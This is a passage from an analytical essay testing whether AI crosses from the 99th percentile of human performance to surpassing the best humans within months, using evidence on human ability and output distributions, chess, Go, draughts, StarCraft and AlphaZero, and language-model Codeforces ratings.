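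The choice of traits is a more serious weakness than the choice of zero. Even in Wechsler's own data, the ratios rise with the complexity of the ability, from the high jump to card sorting to the substitution test. Jensen states as general laws that differences between people grow as tasks become more complex, and that they grow with practice unless the task has a low ceiling. Reaction time is a simple task with a physical floor, so both laws predict an unusually narrow range, and its SD is 12% of the mean. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found that the SD of workers' output was about 19% of the mean in simple jobs and 48% in complex ones. Most of the work people want AI to do is complex and takes years to learn.

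Reaction time is also a poor measure of a person's reasoning. Performance on a single simple test correlates only weakly with general intelligence, although Jensen finds a stronger correlation when he combines several timed tasks.

AI Impacts looks at performance on tasks people care about and concludes, contrary to Wechsler, that the human range is large. That choice of tasks may exaggerate the range, just as Wechsler's choice understates it, because people tend to hold contests in things at which they visibly differ. Wechsler thought that a genius differs only slightly in capacity from a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in what they produce.

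### What follows for machines

Machines are so far outside the human range on some of these traits that they pass the 99th percentile and the best human at almost the same moment. Branwen estimates that a purpose-built circuit could react to light in about a trillionth of a second, roughly 240 billion times as fast as the average person. An engineer would have to slow such a device down on purpose to make it beat 99% of people but lose to the fastest. Memory span is similar. One kilobyte, a tiny amount by modern standards, holds about 2,000 digits, and Branwen puts the span of computers in the trillions of digits.

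Machines pass everyone at once on both reaction time and memory span because electronics is good at switching and storage. The width of the human range makes no difference, so neither case supports the narrow-band argument. The fastest person is at most 1.7 times as fast as someone at the 99th percentile, while the mnemonist remembers at least 30 times as many digits. In the crossing-time formula, the development needed per unit of distance is almost zero for both traits, so the distance hardly matters.

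The advantage doesn't carry over to every trait in Wechsler's table. To do well at the high jump, a robot needs a suitable body as well as fast circuits. Reading requires understanding text as well as moving it quickly. Telephone networks carry compressed speech at 4,750 bits per second or more, about a hundred times the human reading rate, without understanding it. Vocabulary is an intermediate case. Branwen estimates that most people know about 25,000 of the millions of words in English, and that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, probably had a vocabulary several times as large. A developer had to train a large model to reach that level, and having a larger vocabulary than any person still didn't make GPT-3 the best writer.

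Where a machine has no such head start, even a narrow human range can take years to cross. Suppose an AI has just reached the 99th percentile on a trait where the best human performs 1.7 times as well as someone at that percentile. An AI that doubles its performance every year would match the best human in about nine months, while one that improves by 10% a year would need five and a half years.

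## Output and achievement, where a few people far exceed the rest

Wechsler thought that a slight advantage in capacity could lead to a vast advantage in achievement, but his ratios don't show how. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor and later promoted eugenics, proposed a mechanism. It depends on the difference between ability, which is how well someone does each part of a task, and output, which is how much finished work they produce. Reward, such as pay or fame, differs from both and can vary much more or much less than either.

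### Publications in research laboratories

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, measured scientists' productivity by their publications. He found that some people produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reproduces Shockley's figures for Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. There, 161 men published 258 papers in four years, an average of 1.6 each, and more than a third published nothing.

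AI Impacts argues against the narrow band using Shockley's results and one year's Putnam mathematics competition, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But it admits it doesn't know how much of the difference comes from underlying mental ability and how much from learning or from traits such as persistence.

Shockley's explanation was that a scientist has to clear several hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, lists the eight he named: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal demands. A scientist's rate of publication is proportional to the chance of clearing all eight, which is the eight separate chances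 multiplied together. Someone who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each hurdle therefore publishes about 26 times as much:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 25.6

If output depended on the average of the eight skills instead, the same scientist would publish only 1.5 times as much. Multiplication also magnifies weaknesses. A scientist who is half as good at every hurdle publishes 1/256 as much, and one who never submits anything publishes nothing, however good the ideas. *Leaky Pipelines* connects this to the O-ring theory in economics, in which one faulty part can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *Giftedness and Genius* (1996), Jensen similarly argued that genius comes from multiplying several traits together, each of which follows a bell curve, to produce exceptional achievement.

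### How much the factors have to vary

Wechsler's narrow ratios and Shockley's wide ones can therefore both be right. If each of the eight skills varies 2.5-fold between people 3 SD below and 3 SD above the median, as in the earlier lognormal example, and the skills are independent, output varies 13-fold over the same range. The best of 8.2 billion people then produces 5.6 times as much as someone at the 99th percentile, compared with 1.8 times for a single skill.

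But if the skills vary this little, nobody would produce 26 times as much as the median person. Someone that productive would be 7.5 SD above the median, or about one person in 30 trillion, because few people are strong at all eight independent skills. Shockley's example requires skills that vary more or tend to go together. If each person is equally good at all eight skills, output varies about 1,500-fold, and the best person produces 130 times as much as someone at the 99th percentile. Real skills are probably neither independent nor perfectly correlated, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how strongly they correlate, which publication counts don't measure.

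Zener fitted the same data with fewer factors. He assumed that each factor is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and found that three were enough to match all of Shockley's examples based on publication rates. With three factors, the highest possible output is eight times the average, or about 13 papers in four years at Los Alamos.

Zener's version has a consequence for premise 2, though he does not discuss it. A scientist at the 99th percentile publishes about eight papers, which is 65% of what the best possible scientist would publish. That maximum is about 14 times the median. Achievement can therefore vary widely among scientists even when the gap between the 99th percentile and the maximum is small.

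Shockley's lognormal curve sets no upper limit on output. If his fiftyfold gap covers the middle 95% of scientists, the best of a million would publish 11 times as much as someone at the 99th percentile. A sample of 161 people has only one or two members above that percentile, too few to show which curve fits the top.

Publication counts also reflect advantages that have little to do with skill. Several commenters under the ecologist's post prefer to explain Shockley's pattern by the Matthew effect, in which early success attracts money, students and collaborators, which bring more success. Co-authorship can also inflate individual counts. *Productivity of a Scientist*, which covers more than 53 million authors and nearly 90 million papers, finds that the number of papers per scientist worldwide fell over the past century while each scientist's own count stayed fairly stable. This can happen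 if more names appear on each paper. A laboratory head whose name goes on every paper may look far more productive than anyone else in the group.

### The dispute over job performance

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) provides the main evidence for very wide differences beyond science. It covers 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, 633,263 people in all, and tests whether a bell curve or a power law fits the results of each sample better. It leaves out ratings by supervisors, because firms often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve.

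The largest group was 490,185 researchers who had published in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The power law fitted better than a bell curve in every field. In agriculture, a bell curve predicts that about 35 of 25,006 authors would have ten or more papers, but 460 did. The results for entertainers were similar. A bell curve predicts that five of 3,313 Grammy nominees would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did. Among politicians, the power law fitted better in 31 of 42 samples.

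Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance had created much of the skew. They set out seven conditions for a fair measure, including that it should reflect what workers do, combine many of their actions, cover the full range of performers and compare people in similar jobs. The Grammy sample does not cover the full range, since it leaves out every musician who was never nominated. When Beck and colleagues used measures that met the conditions better, the bell curve usually fitted better too.

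Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* describes a key demonstration about samples drawn only from the upper tail of a bell curve. Of the people more than 2 SD above the mean, 94% are less than 3 SD above it, and only one in 700 is more than 4 SD above it. A researcher who saw only this group would find most people clustered near the bottom and a few far ahead, even though the whole population follows a bell curve.

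This criticism matters more to an employer, who also has to manage weak and average staff, than to someone asking about the top one per cent. But O'Boyle and Aguinis's method has another weakness that does affect the top, because it showed only which of two curves fitted less badly. The power law's average misfit for researchers was 23,888 on their measure, which is far less than the bell curve's 44 trillion but still indicates a poor fit.

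A power law can greatly overestimate the extreme, as terms served in the US House of Representatives show. Of the 8,976 people who had served by 2009, 173 had served more than 13 terms, whereas a bell curve would predict at most 13 such people. A power law with an exponent of 2 that matches this count would predict a record of about 180 terms, or 360 years. The longest-serving member, John Dingell, was in his 28th term, roughly twice the 99th percentile.

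Aguinis later moved away from the pure power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, by Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, compared several families of curves on 229 samples and found that an exponential tail fit best in three-quarters of them. With such a tail, the number of people who reach a given output falls by the same factor with each additional unit. A few people still far exceed the average, but the best of a million produces only about three times as much as someone at the 99th percentile.

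Output varies less in ordinary jobs. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch corrected their 1990 estimates for measurement error and for employers not hiring at random. They found that the SD of output was 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex jobs, and considerably higher in sales. One would expect variation to increase with complexity if complex work multiplies more skills together, but the increase doesn't prove that this is the cause.

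### Programmers

Programming is the usual example of a complex job in which some people are ten times as productive as others. The most famous figure, 28 to 1, comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968) by Sackman, Erikson and Grant. They tested whether programmers find errors faster working directly at a computer than handing in their programs and waiting for results. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote an algebra program and a maze program. The slowest took 170 hours to remove the errors from the algebra program and the fastest took 6.

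Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist, criticised this comparison in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999). The 28:1 figure mixes people who worked under different conditions, so part of the gap comes from differences in how they accessed the computer. It also divides the worst result by the best, so it depends on only two of the twelve people, and one person getting stuck can double it. Prechelt gathered working times from many later experiments and found that the typical time of the slowest quarter was usually around two to four times that of the fastest quarter.

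His data come from short tasks, and large projects may magnify the differences. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from when GPT-4 was current, describes a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each. The project takes four times as long, and more layers of planning multiply the delay further. This is Shockley's argument again, but the essay offers it as a model and doesn't measure any projects.

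The table below uses these findings to calculate the ratio that matters for premise 2, which is the best performer's output divided by that of someone at the 99th percentile of the same field. The rows for jobs and programmers assume lognormal distributions, and the programmer row uses a ratio of three between the fastest and slowest quarters.

| Evidence or model | Best of 1,000 ÷ 99th percentile | Best of 1 million ÷ 99th percentile |
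|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs (Hunter and colleagues) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Complex jobs (Hunter and colleagues) | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Programmers (Prechelt) | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Exponential tail (Joo and colleagues) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Scientists, three factors with a maximum (Zener) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Scientists, lognormal (Shockley) | 2.1 | 11 |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 3.2 | 100 |

In a field of 1,000 people, the choice of curve hardly matters, because even the power law gives a ratio of only about three. In a field of a million, the estimates run from 1.5 to 100. Most of the evidence on jobs points to a ratio of around three. The very high estimates come from extending a power law far beyond the data.

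### Why pay exaggerates differences in talent

People often judge how much better the best performers are by their earnings or fame, which can be badly misleading, as Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Hearing several mediocre singers is no substitute for hearing one excellent singer, so audiences prefer the best even if the difference is small. A recording also costs about the same to make whether a thousand people buy it or ten million. The best singer can therefore serve most of the market, and someone who is almost as good earns far less.

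In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimate the size of a similar effect among chief executives. In their model the most talented executive runs the largest firm, the second most talented runs the second largest, and so on. A tiny improvement in management is worth a lot of money to a huge firm, so large firms outbid smaller ones for slightly better people. The best executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th-best, but they estimate that replacing the 250th-best with the best would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%. For a firm worth $100 billion, that is $16 million.

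These figures rest on the assumption that firms pay for talent. If boards overpay executives for other reasons, pay is an even weaker measure of ability. The model also measures talent by its effect on a firm's value, and a chief executive far more able than a rival might still have little effect on a company with 100,000 employees.

Salaries inside an organisation can instead understate differences in output. According to the ecologist's post, Shockley observed that a laboratory might pay its best researcher only 50 to 100% more than its average one, even though the best produces at least ten times as much. He concluded that laboratories should hire the most productive people even at much higher salaries. Reward can exaggerate or understate differences in output depending on the market, so it is a poor measure of how much an AI at the 99th percentile must improve to exceed all humans.

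Luck also widens the range of rewards. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, mentions the claim that the top 1% of startup founders get 80% of the equity value. If so, the average founder in the top 1% gets about 400 times as much as the average founder in the rest. But the top 1% are the founders whose companies succeeded, and many of them may have been no more able than founders whose companies failed. 80,000 Hours therefore asks how much people differ in predictable ways, and warns that others often oversell the differences.

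### The distance an AI has to cover

If the best person in a field produces more than twice as much as someone at the 99th percentile, more than half of the distance from zero output to the best person's output lies within the top 1%. This seems likely for complex work in a field of a million people. An AI that outperforms 99% of the people in such a field may have covered only a third of that distance, which is a serious objection to premise 2.

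The distance looks much shorter in terms of ability. In the example with eight independent skills, the best person in the world produces 5.6 times as much as someone at the 99th percentile. An AI that starts at the 99th percentile and is equally good at all eight skills can close this gap by improving each of them by 24%:

5.6^(1 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.24

If a new generation of AI improves every skill by a quarter, it crosses the top one per cent in one step. Second Thoughts makes a similar point about earlier language models, where a modest gain in ability turned some tasks from impossible to easy. If only one of the eight skills improves, it has to become 5.6 times better to do the same. And if the AI cannot do one part of the task at all, improving the other parts does not help.

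Much of the disagreement between writers comes from this difference, since Yudkowsky describes a narrow range of ability and AI Impacts finds a wide range of performance. Both can be right under the multiplying model. AI could cross a wide range of output quickly, because a small gain in each ability may be enough. Even if the range of ability is narrow, the last step can still be important, because it may increase output severalfold.

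Output matters more for risk, since an AI affects the world through the work it completes, such as designing a drug or breaking into a computer network. Ability matters for timing, because it is what developers improve. The combination of the two gives the least warning, since the AI's effects could grow most during a short final stretch of development.

Output can also run into limits that extra ability doesn't remove. Second Thoughts points out that an assembly-line worker can't move faster than the line, and that AI researchers must wait for expensive training runs. Its author doesn't know whether a superintelligent AI would speed up AI research by a factor of three or a thousand.

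An AI can also raise its output without becoming more able, by running as several copies. Six copies at the 99th percentile could match the best person's 5.6-fold output in routine work that people can divide up. Other work is like Rosen's example of singers, in which several mediocre performances don't add up to one outstanding one. Many physicists worked at the same time as Einstein, but according to Second Thoughts, physicists generally think general relativity might have come much later without him. More physicists of ordinary talent might not have found it any sooner, and the same could be true of a million copies of an AI only slightly better than they were.

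## Game-playing programs: from strong human play to champion play

In a few games, programs have played people in public for decades, so we can look up how long AI took to get from one human level to the next. Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts looked this up for four games in 2020. For each game, they dated the first program to play as well as a human beginner and the first to play at or near the level of the best human.

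| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Program at about 800 Elo, 1957 | Program rated above any human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Programs better than beginners, before 1987 | Program better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| Draughts (checkers) | Program demonstrated on television, about 1956 | Program level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
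| StarCraft | Bots that beat a new player, 1998 | Program beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |

Only the chess figure rests on ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 Elo points and superhuman play above the highest rating any human has held. The start date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. Another chart shows a machine above 1,000 points in 1950, but Grace chose the later date to avoid exaggerating the human range. The end date is the year the program Rybka reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Grace did not use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Using 1997 would make the crossing 40 years long.

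The other three are rougher. Early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about their strength. For the top level, Grace used AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which won a three-game match against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version could win 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would have won more than half.

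Nobody knows how well Arthur Samuel's draughts program played when he showed it on television in 1956. The later program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls the data somewhat unreliable, since most of it comes from conflicting accounts on Wikipedia.

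The StarCraft row should not count as a full crossing. Korzekwa (2020) labels it "beginner to superhuman", but the row ends with a victory over MaNa, a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The summary of AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) more accurately describes this as "high professional human level". The row also combines two games, since the early bots played the original StarCraft and the program that beat MaNa played StarCraft II.

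Even with these faults, the figures are strong evidence against the idea that AI goes from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in a month. They are weaker evidence about progress within the top one per cent, because programs could have spent most of those decades below that level.

### From master to world champion in chess

Chess ratings describe people who play in tournaments, so rated players are the natural reference population. AI Impacts quotes a rule of thumb that puts the average player at 1500 and the professional level at 2200. Assuming ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 300, the 99th percentile is about 2200, which is also the rating at which an American player becomes a master. A champion rated 2850 is 650 points above a master, who would expect to score about two points in 100 games against him.

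Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, was the first computer to reach a master's rating. Dana Mackenzie, who beat Belle around 1983 while playing for a Princeton team, recalls that its rating had just passed 2200, the master threshold. Chess Programming Wiki dates the rating to 1981, but that may be the year Thompson and Condon developed the machine.

Programs reached grandmaster strength about five years later. Deep Thought, built by a team of students at Carnegie Mellon University, began competing in May 1988. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reports that it tied for second in a field of more than 20 masters that month. In August it beat Igor Ivanov, an international master whom most people considered as strong as an average grandmaster. According to Time, it also beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in its first year, and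 the Fredkin prize it won was for the first computer with a grandmaster's rating.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Programs took about 14 years to go from master strength to beating the champion in a match, and nine years to get there from grandmaster strength. If we count instead to 2006, when a program's rating passed every human's, the figures are 23 and 18 years. Programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so the later date isn't exact either.

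In 1984, when Belle already had its master's rating, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. A computer did so 13 years later.

Among all adults, the 99th percentile may be an ordinary club player. Programs took longer to get from that level to champion play, because they reached club strength before master strength. Programs on cheap home computers improved similarly, some years behind the specialised machines. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the yearly winners on a Swedish rating list, which starts in 1984 with a program rated 1631. A program on that list passed the best humans in 2005, 21 years after the list began at club level.

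### The 10,000th-best player

A defender of the narrow band can answer that a master, or a club player, is not really close to the top. In an online discussion of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, one writer distinguished the whole human range from the range of top experts, whom he defined as people who have practised for at least ten years and see the skill as their life's calling. He wrote that GPT-4 would not be among the world's 10,000 best chief executives. He was fairly sure that once an AI ranked 9,999th, superintelligence would be less than a year away. He applied the same argument to novelists and machine learning researchers.

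Another participant tested this on chess, where rankings are public. The 10,000th player is rated about 2,400 and the best about 2,850, a gap of at least 450 points. From AI Impacts' chess figures, he estimated that programs took about seven or eight years to close that gap.

A lead of 450 points means that the stronger player scores about 93% on average, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−450 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.93

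In 100 games against the world's 10,000th player, the champion could score 93% with 86 wins and 14 draws. The 10,000th player would therefore almost never win, although he plays better than nearly everyone who has ever played chess. The replier estimated the practical range, from the weakest one per cent to the champion, at about 2,400 points. The gap between the 10,000th player and the champion is nearly a fifth of that range.

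The estimate of seven or eight years holds up reasonably well. Programs on the Swedish list gained about 1,220 points in 21 years, or 58 a year. At that pace, gaining 450 points takes just under eight years. At the slower average pace of AI Impacts' whole 49-year crossing, it takes ten and a half. The specialised machines needed at least nine years, since Deep Thought was already above 2,400 in 1988.

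The first writer called these great points and said that "top-1,000" would have suited his argument better. He had assumed that there were more aspiring novelists than competitive game players, but was no longer sure. The one-year forecast is still wrong for chess if we start from the top 1,000. If the 1,000th player has about 2,500 points, the gap is still 350 points, or six years at the pace of the Swedish list.

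A rank of 10,000 is also far above the 99th percentile of most groups. Hundreds of millions of people have played chess at some time. Among 200 million players, the 10,000th best is at the 99.995th percentile, and the top 1% is two million people. If programs took seven years or more to pass the last 10,000, they took longer to pass all two million. The 99% claim is therefore harder to defend than the forecast about chief executives, at least in chess.

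### Go and draughts

Go provides the best evidence that a program can move quickly from strong human play to champion play. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Five months later, in March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, four games to one. Albert Zobrist had written the first Go program in 1968, so programmers had worked on the game for 47 years before any program beat a professional without a handicap.

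Five months is close to the "weeks or months" of the original claim, but the interval starts too late to test it, because Fan Hui was a professional, well above the 99th percentile of people who play Go regularly. He was still far from the top among professionals, at around 600th in the world. Lee was no longer the top-ranked player in 2016, and counting to Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017 instead makes the interval 19 months.

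The best Go programs before AlphaGo played like strong amateurs on internet servers by about 2012. If that was roughly the 99th percentile of active players, programs took another four years to beat Lee Sedol, or five to beat Ke Jie, much less time than in chess. The writer who narrowed his claim to the top 1,000 would be right about Go, since AlphaGo went from beating a player of about that rank to beating the best in a year and a half. He also noted that chess programs stayed at the level of human professionals much longer than programs for other games did, and offered several possible reasons, including the nature of chess and how little effort researchers had put into the other games.

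Draughts took longer than either. In 1962, Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, who won the Connecticut state championship four years later. Nealey called himself a master, but the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on Chinook, found that his tournament results never justified the title. If Nealey was near the 99th percentile of regular players, it took 32 years to get from that level to Chinook's match with Tinsley in 1994. One win is weak evidence of the program's level, so the true figure could be shorter.

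Even in 1994 Chinook had not beaten Tinsley, who was far better than his closest rival. If Tinsley had never taken up draughts, Chinook would probably have passed the best human sooner. A power law predicts that the time a program takes to go from strong human play to champion play can depend on luck in this way, because one exceptional person can make it much longer.

### AlphaStar and the last fraction of a per cent

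StarCraft II is the only one of these games for which developers reported percentiles. Two players command armies in real time, and neither sees everything the other does. DeepMind announced its project in November 2016. Nearly two years later, *TStarBots* (2018), a paper on another program, reported that the program could beat some Platinum and Diamond players in an informal test. Platinum is the middle of the game's seven leagues, and Diamond is the league above it.

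DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, first TLO and then MaNa, by five games to none each in December 2018. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, TLO was not playing the race (one of three armies a player can choose) he specialises in, but MaNa was playing his. Critics objected that AlphaStar could act with superhuman speed and precision, so DeepMind limited its speed before the next test.

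That test took place on Battle.net, the game's official online service, where AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured it at three stages:

- After learning only to imitate recorded human games, it ranked above 84% of players.
- After 27 days of training in a league of rival versions of itself, it was in the top 0.5%.
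- After 44 days, it was in the top 0.15% on average.

The reference population was ranked players on the European server, about 90,000 people according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The top 0.5% is 450 people and the top 0.15% is 135. AlphaStar passed the 99th percentile within its first 27 days of league training, and about 315 more players in the following 17 days. If each place in the ranking were equally hard to gain, it would have needed only about another week to pass the remaining 135.

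Scientific American reports that AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player, unlike the programs for chess and Go, but that DeepMind still declared the challenge complete. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher who works on StarCraft, said that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level" and pointed to its weakness against unfamiliar strategies. The anonymous test partly hid this weakness, because opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings don't directly measure how well it would perform against opponents who play it repeatedly.

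A few days later, AlphaStar played Serral, one of the best players in the world, at a games convention. A fan-forum thread with posts by franzji and CyanApple (2019) includes a report, based on TLO's tweets, that AlphaStar won four games to one. Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts, which matters in a game that professionals play at more than 300 actions a minute. One poster who had studied AlphaStar's recorded games thought that it repeatedly fell for the same trap. A win under these conditions is some evidence that AlphaStar could compete with the best players, but not that it had surpassed them.

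*TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that its StarCraft II program played four invited players from the top two leagues and beat one of them, a top-50 player on the Korean and Chinese servers, by four games to one. SCC, another program from 2020, reportedly beat professionals at a live event. Neither result shows that a program can reliably beat the world's best players under fair conditions. A program passed 99% of StarCraft II players in 2019, but there is no agreement on when, or whether, one has passed them all.

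### Training time and research time

In some games, AI seems to have crossed the range of human skill within hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of a game, started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. After four hours of training in chess, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program already far above any human. In shogi (Japanese chess), it overtook the champion program Elmo in less than two hours, and in Go it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in eight hours of training.

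AlphaZero went from below beginner to above champion level in chess in less than four hours, and the part above the 99th percentile took only a fraction of that time. Training was this fast partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games they produced in four hours. AlphaZero also needed a separate training run for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

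The research took far longer than the training. AlphaZero appeared 60 years after the first complete chess program, and its method built on AlphaGo and decades of earlier work on search, neural networks and learning from self-play. Once researchers had the method, a computer could repeat the progress from strong human play to champion play in an afternoon.

The 99% claim concerns research time, because the crossing time runs from the *first* AI to reach the lower level to the first to reach the higher one. In chess, these were Belle and Deep Blue. AlphaZero came 20 years after Deep Blue, and its four hours of training show how quickly a finished method can repeat a crossing, but not how soon after Belle anyone could have found such a method.

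Training time matters when the first AI to reach the 99th percentile is still being trained. This happened in StarCraft II, where no program before AlphaStar had come close to the top players. If AlphaStar had improved as smoothly as AlphaZero, it would have gone from the 99th percentile to surpassing all humans within days. Its developers ended the training after 44 days, when it had passed the 99th percentile but not the best humans.

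A training run like AlphaZero's would give people outside the laboratory little warning. Outsiders saw only the finished AlphaZero and had no chance to play the version that was briefly as good as a master. This did no harm in chess, because players had already spent decades with weaker programs. People would lack that experience in a field where the first strong AI came out of a single run.

### Whether games are a fair sample

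Most of these cases are board games, which people who argue that human ability spans a narrow band consider exceptional. AI Impacts describes the view that for most problems AI will soon close the gap between a mediocre human and an excellent one, and concedes that slow crossings may be less common outside board games. Four of the five crossing times listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* are for games.

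Games may be unusual because champions have trained for many years and most people have not, so much of the human range in chess or Go may reflect practice rather than ability. One participant in another online discussion guessed that an ordinary person who trained hard at Go could become a fairly strong amateur, and that perhaps ten handicap stones would separate an unusually weak player from the best if both were fully trained. (A stone is the head start that makes up for one rank of difference.) He estimated that, at AlphaZero's strength, doubling the network's size was worth about one stone, so ten stones would correspond to a network about 1,000 times as large. If he is right, removing the effects of practice makes the range smaller but not tiny.

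AI progressed faster on some tasks outside board games. AI Impacts estimates that Watson, IBM's program for the television quiz Jeopardy, took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best players. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that programs for naming the objects in photographs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that they took two years to get from average human accuracy, in 2015, to half the human error rate. Labelling photographs is a poor test of progress through the top one per cent, however, because no ranking of people shows how far the best labeller is above the 99th percentile.

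Progress in poker was slower. The same project dates the first better-than-average program for limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes, to 1997 and an unbeatable one to 2015, 18 years later. But being unbeatable is much harder than beating the best human. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, so programs may have crossed the range from average to best human play in little more than ten years.

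Games have the best measurements, which is the reply to the charge of bias. The rules stay the same for decades, wins are objective, and chess players have ratings that allow comparisons across generations. Almost no profession has anything similar. For example, nobody could confidently identify the 9,999th-best chief executive, let alone the year in which an AI overtook that person.

This advantage has limits. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers have tested many programs almost exclusively against professionals, so it is often unclear when a program reached lower levels of play, including the 99th percentile. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) cites doubts about whether matches between people and AI compare skill fairly, since the two often use very different interfaces. The human standard also changes. Magnus Carlsen, who has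 called AlphaZero his hero, holds the highest human chess rating on record, and AI Impacts suspects that the record would be lower if players could not have learned from machines.

Chess programs took at least nine years to get from grandmaster to champion level, so exceeding nearly all humans does not guarantee that an AI will exceed the rest within months. This one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every task, but the sample of games is biased, so it cannot show how common such slow progress is. Even within the sample, the time varies widely, from a year and a half for the last stage of AlphaGo's progress to perhaps three decades in draughts.

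## Language models: from ordinary to top human results since 2023

Language models learn to predict text and can then attempt almost any task that people can put into words. The same model can write programs, prove theorems and argue about politics, so its progress depends less on the quirks of one game than a chess program's does. Since 2023, companies have tested language models on contests that rank hundreds or thousands of people. These rankings show roughly when a model passed the median entrant, the 99th percentile and the winner, though in many cases only the developer has confirmed the result.

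### Codeforces ratings

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and rates competitors on a scale like chess Elo. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings for several of the company's systems. OpenAI calculated these ratings itself by simulating contests from December 2023 and 2024, with the original time limits and test cases.

| System | Date | Rating | Percentile of competitors |
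|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, a version of o1 tuned for contests | Autumn 2024 | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI's models went from the 11th percentile to the 99.8th in seven months. The field as a whole took longer, because GPT-4o was not the best system at these contests when it was released. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 had already reached the 85th percentile in December 2023. It generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and submitted the ten most promising.

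At the 99.8th percentile, o3 was still far below the best human. A Codeforces discussion from February 2025, *So it's official O3 mini reached +2k and O3 2700 ELO ratings*, shows the site's leader, tourist, with 3856 points, 1,132 more than o3. By the rating formula used in chess, o3 would finish ahead of him about once in 680 contests.

GPT-4o's rating is 3,048 points below tourist's, and more than a third of that gap lies within the top 0.2% of competitors. On this scale, premise 2 is false because the 99th percentile is not close to the best human.

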